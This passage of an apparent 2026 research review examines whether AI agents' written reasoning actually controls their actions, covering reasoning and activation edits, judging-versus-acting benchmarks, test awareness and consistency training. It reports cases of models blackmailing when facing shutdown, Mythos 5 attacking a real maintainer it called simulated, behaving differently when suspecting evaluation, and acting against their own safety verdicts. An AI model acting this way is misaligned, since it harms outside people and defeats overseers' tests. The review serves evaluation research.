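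Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, replaced or corrected the reasoning of two models that control machines, with very different results. One was a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. Approaching a junction where it was to turn left, it reasoned that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the left-turn arrow was yellow. Given correct reasoning, it slowed down. In 300 difficult simulated drives, correcting the reasoning as the model wrote it reduced the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. The researchers had selected drives in which the uncorrected model went badly off course, so rerunning it without corrections might also have reduced collisions. But picking the best of four uncorrected pieces of reasoning left the share at 15.3%, which suggests that the corrections helped.

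The other model, DeepThinkVLA, controls a robot arm. Corrections raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but it completed no more tasks than before. The researchers then replaced all of its reasoning in 100 simulated tasks.

| Reasoning given to the robot arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91% |
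| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

With so few tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. Still, a robot arm that followed its reasoning should have done badly when "grasp" was changed to "release" in that reasoning. The edits changed its gripper commands about a fifth to a quarter of the time, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful edits did. If Karnik and colleagues had counted only changed commands, they would have concluded that the arm acted on its reasoning.

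### Editing the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Cox and colleagues used probes to predict models' final answers from their activations just before the reasoning began. The probes predicted well on most tasks, but they did worst on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped the models most.

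A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the activations towards "yes" or "no" while the model reasoned, and this often reversed the answer. In one case the model had to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Under a push towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered "yes". The push, rather than the evidence, had produced both the false premise and the answer it supported.

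The researchers kept pushing throughout the reasoning, so the push may have changed the answer by changing what the model wrote. The result therefore does not show that the answer bypassed the reasoning. Strong pushes also damage a model. Random pushes of the same size often moved the answers towards guesswork, though they reversed fewer answers than the targeted pushes did. Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, in which neither kind of push reversed many answers.

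For agents, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a similar direction in the activations that influences whether a model calls a tool. This direction carries over between tools and types of request. Probes may also help detect the influence of hidden hints. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), probes distinguished answers caused by a hint from answers that merely agreed with it better than a monitor that read the reasoning did. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which builders who rent a model from a company usually lack.

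### Reasoning written after the choice has settled

Cutting a model's reasoning at many points and forcing an answer each time shows roughly when the model settles on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* with three models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They measured the model's confidence in its forced answer after each sentence and found that it usually jumped at a single sentence, often well before the end. One Gemma model reached that point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, after 43 to 68%. Much of the later reasoning looked like careful rechecking but rarely changed the answer.

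To test the later text, they altered a fifth of the numbers in it. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers in the text up to the jump. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model could still read its intact working from before the jump when the later text was altered, but had nothing else to read when the earlier text was altered. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text had some effect.

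The type of question also matters. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that two large models often settled on an answer to easy recall questions almost immediately, long before another model could identify that answer from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the text tracked the model's leaning much more closely. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, seem to find the opposite. In their results, early commitment increased with difficulty and predicted flawed reasoning. The two groups used different models and tasks, and early commitment may also mean different things. Settling early does no harm when the model remembers the answer, but on a hard problem the model is probably guessing and then defending its guess.

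Mendi and Bent's assistant decided late in its reasoning whether to speak. Until three-quarters of the way through, a probe predicted the decision no better than a simple classifier that saw only the conversation. By the end, the probe's predictions were almost perfect, although it may simply have been picking up what the model had just written. Because results vary this much, a builder can't assume that the first half of an agent's reasoning determines its action, and has to test this on her own agent and task.

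### Beliefs, values and the belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues applied several of these methods to an agent and tried to measure whether its actions fitted its beliefs. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs through one nine-by-nine version of the key-and-door grid. At every step it saw the whole map and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves.

The researchers estimated beliefs by training probes on the activations to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible state of the grid. To estimate values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a value to each state so that, as far as possible, the moves the agent chose lead to higher-valued states than the moves it didn't choose.

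With a belief and a set of values, they could calculate expected regret, the amount an action is expected to lose compared with the best action in each possible state. They divided it into two parts. Write *V*(*s*, *a*) for the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and E for the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by its belief. If the agent takes action *a*, and *a*′ ranges over all the available actions, then

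*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*V*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max over *a*′ of *V*(*s*, *a*′)] − max over *a*′ of E[*V*(*s*, *a*′)]

and *R* + *I* is the total expected regret. *R* is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the action that looks best given the agent's belief. *I* is the value of perfect information, the further gain the agent could expect if it learned the true state before choosing.

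Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that a door is open. Going through is worth 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked, while fetching the key is worth 0.4 either way. Going through therefore has an expected value of 0.8, twice that of fetching the key, but the agent fetches the key.

- Going through has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and fetching the key has 0.4, so *R* = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.
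- An agent that knew the true state would go through if the door was open and fetch the key if it was locked, for an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. So *I* = 0.88 − 0.8 = 0.08.
- The total is 0.48, and most of it comes from acting against the belief.

*R* would still be 0.4 if the door turned out to be locked, making fetching the key the right move. *R* measures whether the action fits the belief, not whether the belief is true or the action succeeds.

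Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for the move the model made when forced to choose without reasoning, and again for the move it made after reasoning.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and values, even though the estimated beliefs became vaguer. The probes located the agent exactly 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. This drop probably doesn't mean the model had lost track of where it was, because in 15 states where the researchers asked it directly about the walls around it, it answered correctly every time, while the probes made mistakes.

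Part of the fall in *R* may also only reflect a better fit between the values and the moves. The researchers fitted the values to the model's own moves, separately with and without reasoning. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, where random guessing among four moves would get 25%. When the values fit the moves better, the moves tend to look more consistent with the values.

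### What redirected the grid-world agent

The evidence from interrupting and editing the model does not depend on those estimates. In 1,276 decisions from 95 of the runs, the model's preferred move settled a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after an average of six changes. These changes seldom came from correcting a fact. The researchers repeatedly asked the model six questions about its surroundings, and only 14 of 682 changes of preference coincided with an answer becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

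The preference usually stayed the same after the halfway point, but new text could still change it. When the researchers inserted reasoning from another decision, the model gave the move matching that reasoning an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move matching the map. This was so whether they inserted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the other reasoning. The model was largely following an argument about a different situation, even though the correct map was in the prompt throughout.

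Adding one sentence that claimed the model's second choice was the correct move, without giving a reason, often made the model switch to it. The model always switched when its probability for the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. So the text controls the action, but this test can't show that the model follows arguments, because an assertion with no argument worked so well.

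Editing the activations mostly failed. Pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8%. The edits may have had so little effect because the model could still draw on its earlier reasoning. The researchers had also picked this spot because it showed how firmly the model had settled on a move, not which move it preferred. Edits elsewhere might work better, as the results on tool calls suggest.

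These results come from one small model on one grid, where the rules never changed and every move had a predictable result. Okcu and colleagues could list all 142 possible states and calculate the best move in each. The backup agent's builder has no such list, so her estimate of *R* would depend on her guesses about what the agent believes and how much it values a spare copy. She can swap the reasoning without making those guesses, as long as she has a set of past decisions and a way to rerun the agent on them without deleting anything.

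## Comparing what an agent judges right with what it does

The same set of past decisions allows another test, which leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged. The builder can ask the agent what it thinks of a proposed action, then see what it does when it faces the same case in its work. Many safety tests skip the second step and treat a model's answer about whether to go ahead with an action as a sign of how it would behave.

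### One case, put two ways

Suppose the integrity check on Thursday's backup has returned an error. In the judging version, the backup agent sees its instructions, the check result and a proposed call that deletes Monday's file, and chooses to proceed, ask the user, request a missing fact or refuse. In the acting version, it gets the same instructions and facts, tools that work on a copy of the storage, and a request to free some space. The builder runs each version several times because the same prompt can produce different answers. The builder then compares how often the agent says it would delete the file with how often it deletes it.

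The judging and acting versions usually differ in more than whether the agent has to act. The judging version draws attention to the deletion, while an agent carrying out a task might never consider Monday's file separately. A menu that lists "ask for permission" reminds the agent that permission may be needed. Choosing a label also differs from composing a tool call. Any of these differences could make the agent look more careful when it judges than when it acts.

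To find out which difference between the judging and acting versions matters, the builder can remove one difference at a time, for example by showing the proposed deletion in the acting version too, or by mentioning permission there. She also needs cases in which deletion is fine, because otherwise an agent that objects to everything will seem to have good judgment.

### Asking for permission

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) makes this comparison for harmless actions that a user may or may not have authorised. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Most come in matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or who will see it. For instance, a request to clean up generated files plausibly covers moving a thumbnail to the Trash, but less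 clearly covers deleting it permanently.

Ten models judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios, and the models agreed with the students' majority label 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. That score means rather little. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that searched for risky words and signs of missing information, and it agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. He had seen the scenarios when he wrote it, but the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so it mostly ignored the features that should matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement, but raising the stakes never changed how often it chose to act.

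The wording of the question also mattered. Across five equivalent formats, the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 varied by only 4.2. Part of any gap between judging and acting may therefore come from differences in how the questions are asked.

For the acting version, Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools. The models did not see the proposed action, but could always ask the user a question. The table also shows how often they went ahead on the 29 scenarios where the text supplies every detail the tool call needs.

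| Model | Asks permission: judging | Asks permission: acting | Goes ahead: judging | Goes ahead: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% | 64.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% | 70.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 64.1% | 60.7% |
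| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% | 61.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% | 45.5% | 81.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% | 62.6% | 84.0% |

Every model asked for permission less often when it acted than when it said what it would do. This doesn't mean that every model was more reckless, because five of the ten also called the proposed tool less often than they had said they would. Some of their runs must have ended another way, such as with an explanation or a request for information. The two Gemini models and Qwen are the worrying cases, because they asked for permission much less often and called the tool much more often.

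Pochampally does not claim to know the cause, since the two versions differed in all the ways described above. Each model called the tool more often in scenarios it judged more acceptable, but the judgments did not show which models would be more cautious in practice.

The problem nearly disappeared when a written rule settled the case. One policy allowed the agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected slot. On 96 such cases, three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy where they should act and where they should ask. They made six mistakes, all of them unnecessary questions. The models can evidently follow a rule about permission, but make mistakes when they have to guess what the user would allow. Writing down which actions need approval is a simple remedy, though it probably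 works best when the rule depends on plain facts, since Wang's poker players often misapplied a rule that depended on their own estimates.

### Deciding whether a command carries out the intended action

When the model writes its own tool call, the builder again needs a definition of "the same action". In DelegationBench, a strict rule like Dong and colleagues', which required every argument to match, accepted 600 of 1,011 calls to the proposed tool. That would suggest that about four in ten calls went wrong.

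Two people from Pochampally's lab then reviewed a sample of 200 calls, including some made after a user's approval, without knowing which model had made each call or what the strict rule had decided. From their labels, he estimated that 93.9% or 96.0% of the 1,011 calls carried out the intended action, depending on the reviewer. Most of the calls the strict rule rejected differed from the intended action only in format. A more lenient program that standardised details such as spacing and calendar formats accepted 89.0% of the calls, and both reviewers approved every call in the sample that it accepted. Because he designed that program after seeing the sample, it may do worse on new calls.

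For the backup agent, a program could reasonably accept calls that differ only in form and leave the rest for a person to check. That person should record separately whether each call does the same thing as the proposed action and whether it is safer. The reviewers found six calls that did something narrower or safer than the proposed action, and labelled them as different but safer. Archiving Monday's backup when the proposal was to delete it is a mismatch, but a much less serious one than deleting Thursday's.

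Runs that end in a question to the user need similar care. Pochampally replied to these questions with a fixed approval and let the model continue. The models went ahead in 117 of the 120 cases where they had simply asked for permission, but in only a third of the cases where they had asked about timing, presumably because a fixed approval doesn't answer a question like "now or tonight?"

### Knowing a risk, spotting it and avoiding it

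Whether an action is permitted is often a matter of opinion. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies actions that are more clearly dangerous. It builds three tests from each of 328 simulated runs in which an agent did something risky.

In one run, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the knowledge test, the model reads a description of this in a sentence or two and judges whether it is risky. In the identification test, it makes the same judgment from the full record, including the tool calls and their results. In the execution test, it gets the record up to just before the risky action and continues from there. Another language model scores the result from 0 to 3 for safety, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

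The last two columns below show the execution test again with remedies that the researchers tried.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety guidelines | Execution with verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
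| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The drop from the first column to the third is enormous, but the design exaggerates it. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would get full marks on the knowledge and identification tests. The near-perfect knowledge scores could therefore reflect a tendency to call anything risky. The execution test used situations in which agents had already failed, and its standard for passing was demanding. The models are also old by now. Still, they were probably better at recognising a danger than at avoiding it, and DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning did not close the gap.

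The remedies use that difference. The verifier, which is the same model in a separate role, reads the record and the agent's proposed action. If it detects a risk, it writes a criticism, and the agent proposes another action. The abstractor rewrites the record as a short general description before the verifier reads it, because the models made their best judgments from such descriptions. In one example about sharing financial data, the verifier flagged the date range when it worked alone, but with the abstract description it detected that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

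Averaged over the eight models tested with the remedies, the pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 45% when the prompt included safety guidelines, and to 69% with the verifier and abstractor. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, a single round of criticism produced most of the improvement. For most models, helpfulness ratings were about the same with the verifier as with the guidelines alone, which is evidence that the verifier did not do well on these risky cases simply by rejecting everything. But Tang and colleagues did not count how often the verifier refused actions that would have been safe, and a builder would want that number before putting a verifier in front of the backup agent.

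### Stating the danger and going ahead

Sometimes an agent states a judgment and acts against it in the same turn. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. One task was to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, a code that lets every user of the computer read, change and run them. The model o4-mini wrote that 777 was insecure and that 700, which gives access only to the owner, was safer. It then set the permissions to 777.

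This resembles Bratman's example of Sam and his bottle of wine, but the case is less clear. The user's instruction asked for 777 but contradicted itself. The agent never firmly concluded that it should refuse. It wrote that if the user still wanted 777, the next step was to run the command, but it did not wait for the user to choose. A separate field for the conclusion would at least have shown whether the agent had decided anything.

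In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but wrote that it should create one anyway because the user had requested it. The model's command matched its conclusion, and the fault was in its reasoning.

Shayegani and colleagues offer these as examples and do not report how common they are. They found that telling agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced how often they pursued a goal blindly, from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. The same prompts made contradictions between thought and action more evident, because agents spelled out the dangers more often. A builder who adds such a prompt may therefore see more contradictions in her logs even though the agent has become safer.

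In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) made 1,249 test items by cutting off 157 recorded runs at points where safety was at issue and varying them. Each of 20 models wrote the next thought and action, and a panel of three language models rated the thought and the action separately. Models generally acted more safely when their thoughts recognised the risk, but even when Llama 3.1 8B described the harm that would follow, about half of its actions were unsafe. In the most common kind of unsafe case, though, the model missed the risk and did as asked.

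How often agents acted unsafely depended heavily on whether the task could be completed safely. When it could, the leading models acted unsafely on 5.4% to 7.4% of items. When any direct way of doing what the user asked would cause harm, they did so on 26.8% to 40.0% of items, and other general-purpose open-weight models did so on 57.9% to 82.6%. These models seem to be fairly good at finding a safe way to complete a task and much worse at stopping when there isn't one. A builder who tested the backup agent only on days when some file was safe to delete would miss most of the unsafe behavior.

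The researchers also removed chances for anyone to review an action before it took effect. In 45 of the 86 cases where a model had originally acted safely, it then acted unsafely. In one case, models had held back from sending customer data outside the company, but sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. That approval may explain the change just as well as the lack of review. The ratings are also imperfect. In the validation sample, a larger panel of five models agreed with people on 78.6% of judgments about whether an action was safe and 68.2% of those about whether the thought recognised the risk.

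### Why a verdict may not reach the action

*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in six other models, which refused harmful requests in text but attempted forbidden tool calls, including 219 times under prompts that stressed safety. A model may lose track of the danger when it moves from judging to acting, or it may retain the information but not use it to choose an action.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tried to distinguish between these explanations in three open-weight models. For each scenario, they asked the models either to give a verdict, ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose between tool calls. Probes trained on the models' activations during judging still separated permitted from forbidden actions fairly well when the models were choosing a call, so the activations still contained that information.

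The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction that produces a BLOCK verdict. This shifted the verdict strongly but hardly affected the choice of tool call. Its effect on that choice was only 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of an equally strong push designed to change the action. The information was therefore present but had little control over the action. The researchers measured preferences only among a fixed set of calls. They also edited the activations at only one position, so edits elsewhere might affect the action more.

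In one of the three models, the researchers replaced the activations at the point of the verdict with those from a version of the scenario that had a different policy. The later action changed a lot when the written verdict flipped between ALLOW and BLOCK, but barely changed when the verdict stayed the same. This suggests that making an agent write its verdict before its command could tie the two together, even if the activations behind the verdict don't.

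### Professed and enacted values

Someone choosing an agent might ask about its general values rather than about particular actions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how well such answers predict choices. They gave ten models and 47 people a standard psychological questionnaire about ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Both groups also answered questions from ValAct-15k, a set of 15,000 questions based on 3,000 situations that people described on Reddit. Each question offers four actions that express different values.

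The researchers then correlated the values each group said it held with the values reflected in its choices. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The models averaged 0.32 and the people reached 0.41, so the models were not much less consistent than the people.

The study measured "enacted" values only by having participants pick an option, so it compares two kinds of questionnaire. When people saw the same question twice, they gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time, so part of their inconsistency is noise. The models' choices also correlated almost perfectly with one another, and at 0.99 with the people's average choices. Because the agreement was so close, the options probably mattered more than the values of whoever was choosing. The kind option may often be the best advice, in which case a professed love of achievement could not predict much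 about the choice. Asking the backup agent about Monday's file is likely to be more informative than asking whether it values caution.

### When the agent thinks it is being tested

Nearly all of these results come from artificial situations, and a model may notice that. The blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues used comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study in which the model faced being shut down. In a version where Claude was asked whether the situation was real, it blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% when it concluded the situation was an evaluation, according to a first-hand account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

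Those figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference. Claude decided for itself in each run whether the scenario was real, and whatever inclined it towards blackmail may also have inclined it to call the scenario real. Changing the reasoning is a better test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated could increase its covert actions, which suggests that the awareness was preventing some of them.

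Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and described him as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They started from the model's summary of its earlier work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

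After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, yet it still attacked in every run after sixteen. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is stronger evidence than DelegationBench provides, because the model had the same record when judging as when acting. The wording of the question still mattered. Six of the seven models tested often attacked where they said an attack would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap when asked whether the maintainer was real.

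Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to support its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found, from any model, favoured carrying on, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. A supervisor who only compares an agent's conclusions with its commands would miss this problem, because "the target is simulated, so I can proceed" is consistent with the attack. The supervisor would also have to check the assumption that the target is simulated.

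A model can doubt that its targets exist without suspecting that anyone is assessing its conduct. It may do things to targets it thinks are fake that it would not do to real people, and it may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects an assessment. Both possibilities complicate comparisons of newer models. In 100 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Their conduct may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of runs and stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate is also hard to interpret.

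Telling a model that its situation is real does not remove its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose prompts said they were deployed still put the probability of an evaluation at 15% to 55%, and text in the style of an AI researcher made them more suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. More convincing files might reduce the second kind, but a dramatic enough task will look like a test in any environment.

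Ordinary work is a better starting point for a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations of real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The backup agent's builder could take the record of an uneventful night, copy the storage as it stood, and change only the result of Thursday's integrity check.

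## Training agents to act on their conclusions

If tests like these show that the backup agent deletes files it has concluded it should keep, the builder can try to fix this with training. She could train the model to imitate records of good decisions, including the reasoning behind them. She could let the agent practise on copies of the storage and reward it whenever the company ends up with free space and a working backup, regardless of the reasoning it wrote. She could reward it for issuing the command that follows from its reasoning. Or she could teach it the company's backup rule and the reasons for the rule, hoping it will apply them to cases nobody wrote down.

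Of these methods, only a reward for agreement directly trains the link between reasoning and command. Agolli's warning applies to this method, since the agent may earn the reward by changing its conclusions rather than its commands. The other methods train the agent to take better actions, which may or may not strengthen the link.

### Rewarding what the action achieves

Schmied and colleagues, whose bandit test found Gemma 2 passing over the buttons it had scored highest, also tried to train such models to choose better. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The model wrote brief reasoning, pressed a button and received the payout as its reward. It lost 5 points if its reply contained no valid action. Training reinforced the reasoning and the action together, without scoring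 the reasoning separately.

The researchers trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 for 30,000 updates each. They measured regret, the total reward a player loses compared with always pressing the best button. If the best button gives an average reward of 0.9, ten presses of a button that averages 0.5 add 4 to the player's regret. Training lowered regret in both models. Before training, the smaller model tried only about 40% of the buttons when it had ten to choose from, and training raised this share by 12 percentage points.

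That still left nearly half of the buttons untried after 50 presses. Adding a bonus of 1 for pressing a new button raised coverage from about 50% to 70%, so payouts alone had apparently rewarded exploration too weakly. Written reasoning helped the training. When the smaller model was trained without reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model that reasoned.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train. A trained model might press more new buttons because it computes better scores, follows its scores more closely, or has picked up a habit of trying new colours. Any of these would raise coverage, so the experiment shows that training improved actions but not whether it narrowed the gap.

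Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller model to imitate games played by the UCB rule, once with only the button choices and once with the written calculation behind each choice. Both versions came close to UCB's own regret. The calculations made no visible difference to play, which leaves a similar doubt about whether the model relied on them or only learned to write them. They expect the calculations to matter more in harder tasks.

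*PaperGuide* (2026) measures the gap between reasoning and action in a trained model, a 7-billion-parameter agent for reading research papers. On a bandit problem with three options, the agent chose correctly in 50.3% of the steps where its reasoning was correct, compared with 41.6% for a general model of the same size, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The improvement is modest, since picking at random would succeed a third of the time. The agent's reasoning was correct in only 16.5% of steps.

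### Rewarding agreement along the whole chain

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model that takes camera images, writes reasoning and outputs a path. They directly rewarded agreement between the reasoning and the path. They had first compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving model on 200 scenes and found that reinforcement learning had often improved its path even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

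Their own model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a coarse action such as "yield" or "keep lane", and then plots the path as a series of points. A second model, which they call Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the coarse action follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the coarse action
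- whether the path also fits the justification

The last check can catch a path that satisfies a vague action like "follow the vehicle ahead" but doesn't slow down for the cyclist named in the justification.

Pinocchio learned from labels that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to ordinary outputs and to outputs with planted contradictions. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against new labels was 87% overall, but 78% on whether the justification followed from the description.

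For each link, Pinocchio estimates the probability that the two parts are consistent. The reward adds the logarithms of the five probabilities to a term for how close the path is to an expert driver's and a term for keeping to the format. The logarithm penalizes glaring contradictions heavily. A link rated 0.05 lowers the reward by about 3, compared with about 0.1 for a link rated 0.9.

The researchers trained on about 100,000 American scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones, with Gemini judging the links.

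| What the training used | Path error | All five links consistent | Path fits coarse action | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Reward for reasoning that predicts the final answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
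| Reward from Pinocchio's five checks | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the outputs considerably more consistent. Adding Pinocchio's checks raised consistency by another 18 percentage points but made the path slightly less accurate. Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and judged the final outputs, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. Even with Pinocchio's checks, almost four in ten outputs contained a contradiction.

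Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then sped up, while the model trained with Pinocchio braked. The researchers report that their model's reasoning and path both responded properly in 7.6% of scenes, 1.6 times the 4.6% rate for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, far too few to show that consistent reasoning helps in rare situations. Their model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, while its reasoning did so in 18.2%.

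### Why agreement is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues argue that a match between reasoning and action is necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient. If a car's reasoning includes a green light that isn't there and concludes that the car should accelerate, then accelerating matches the reasoning. The checks on earlier links are meant to catch the false green light.

Passing all five checks isn't sufficient either, because the model could compute its path straight from the image and write flawless reasoning separately. The researchers prove only that every check will pass if each written step determines the next and the checker is perfect. Only editing the reasoning, as Karnik and colleagues tried with their robot arm, could show whether the path depends on it.

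The proof that agreement is necessary for faithfulness assumes that a step which produces the next one also supports it. Gemma 2 gave the untried buttons infinite scores, then contradicted those scores by ranking green highest. If that text accurately recorded how the model chose, it was faithful despite the contradiction. Penalising the contradiction might teach the model to choose better, or only to leave the infinite scores out of its account. Agreement is still necessary if a supervisor is to predict the action from the reasons, which is probably what matters most to a builder.

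### Teaching a policy and the reasons for it

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught its early reasoning models to consult a safety policy. OpenAI put the relevant policy text in the prompt and collected replies whose reasoning referred to it. A second model, given the policies, filtered the replies. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so the model had to recall the policy. After that, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policies.

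OpenAI reported that o1 was better than its earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and that the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. The main results came from chat, where the action is to answer or refuse, and o1 differed from the earlier models in more than its safety training. In 2025, several groups adapted the method by training one model on another's reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) follows up on this work and attributes unsafe behavior to the base model that received the new training.

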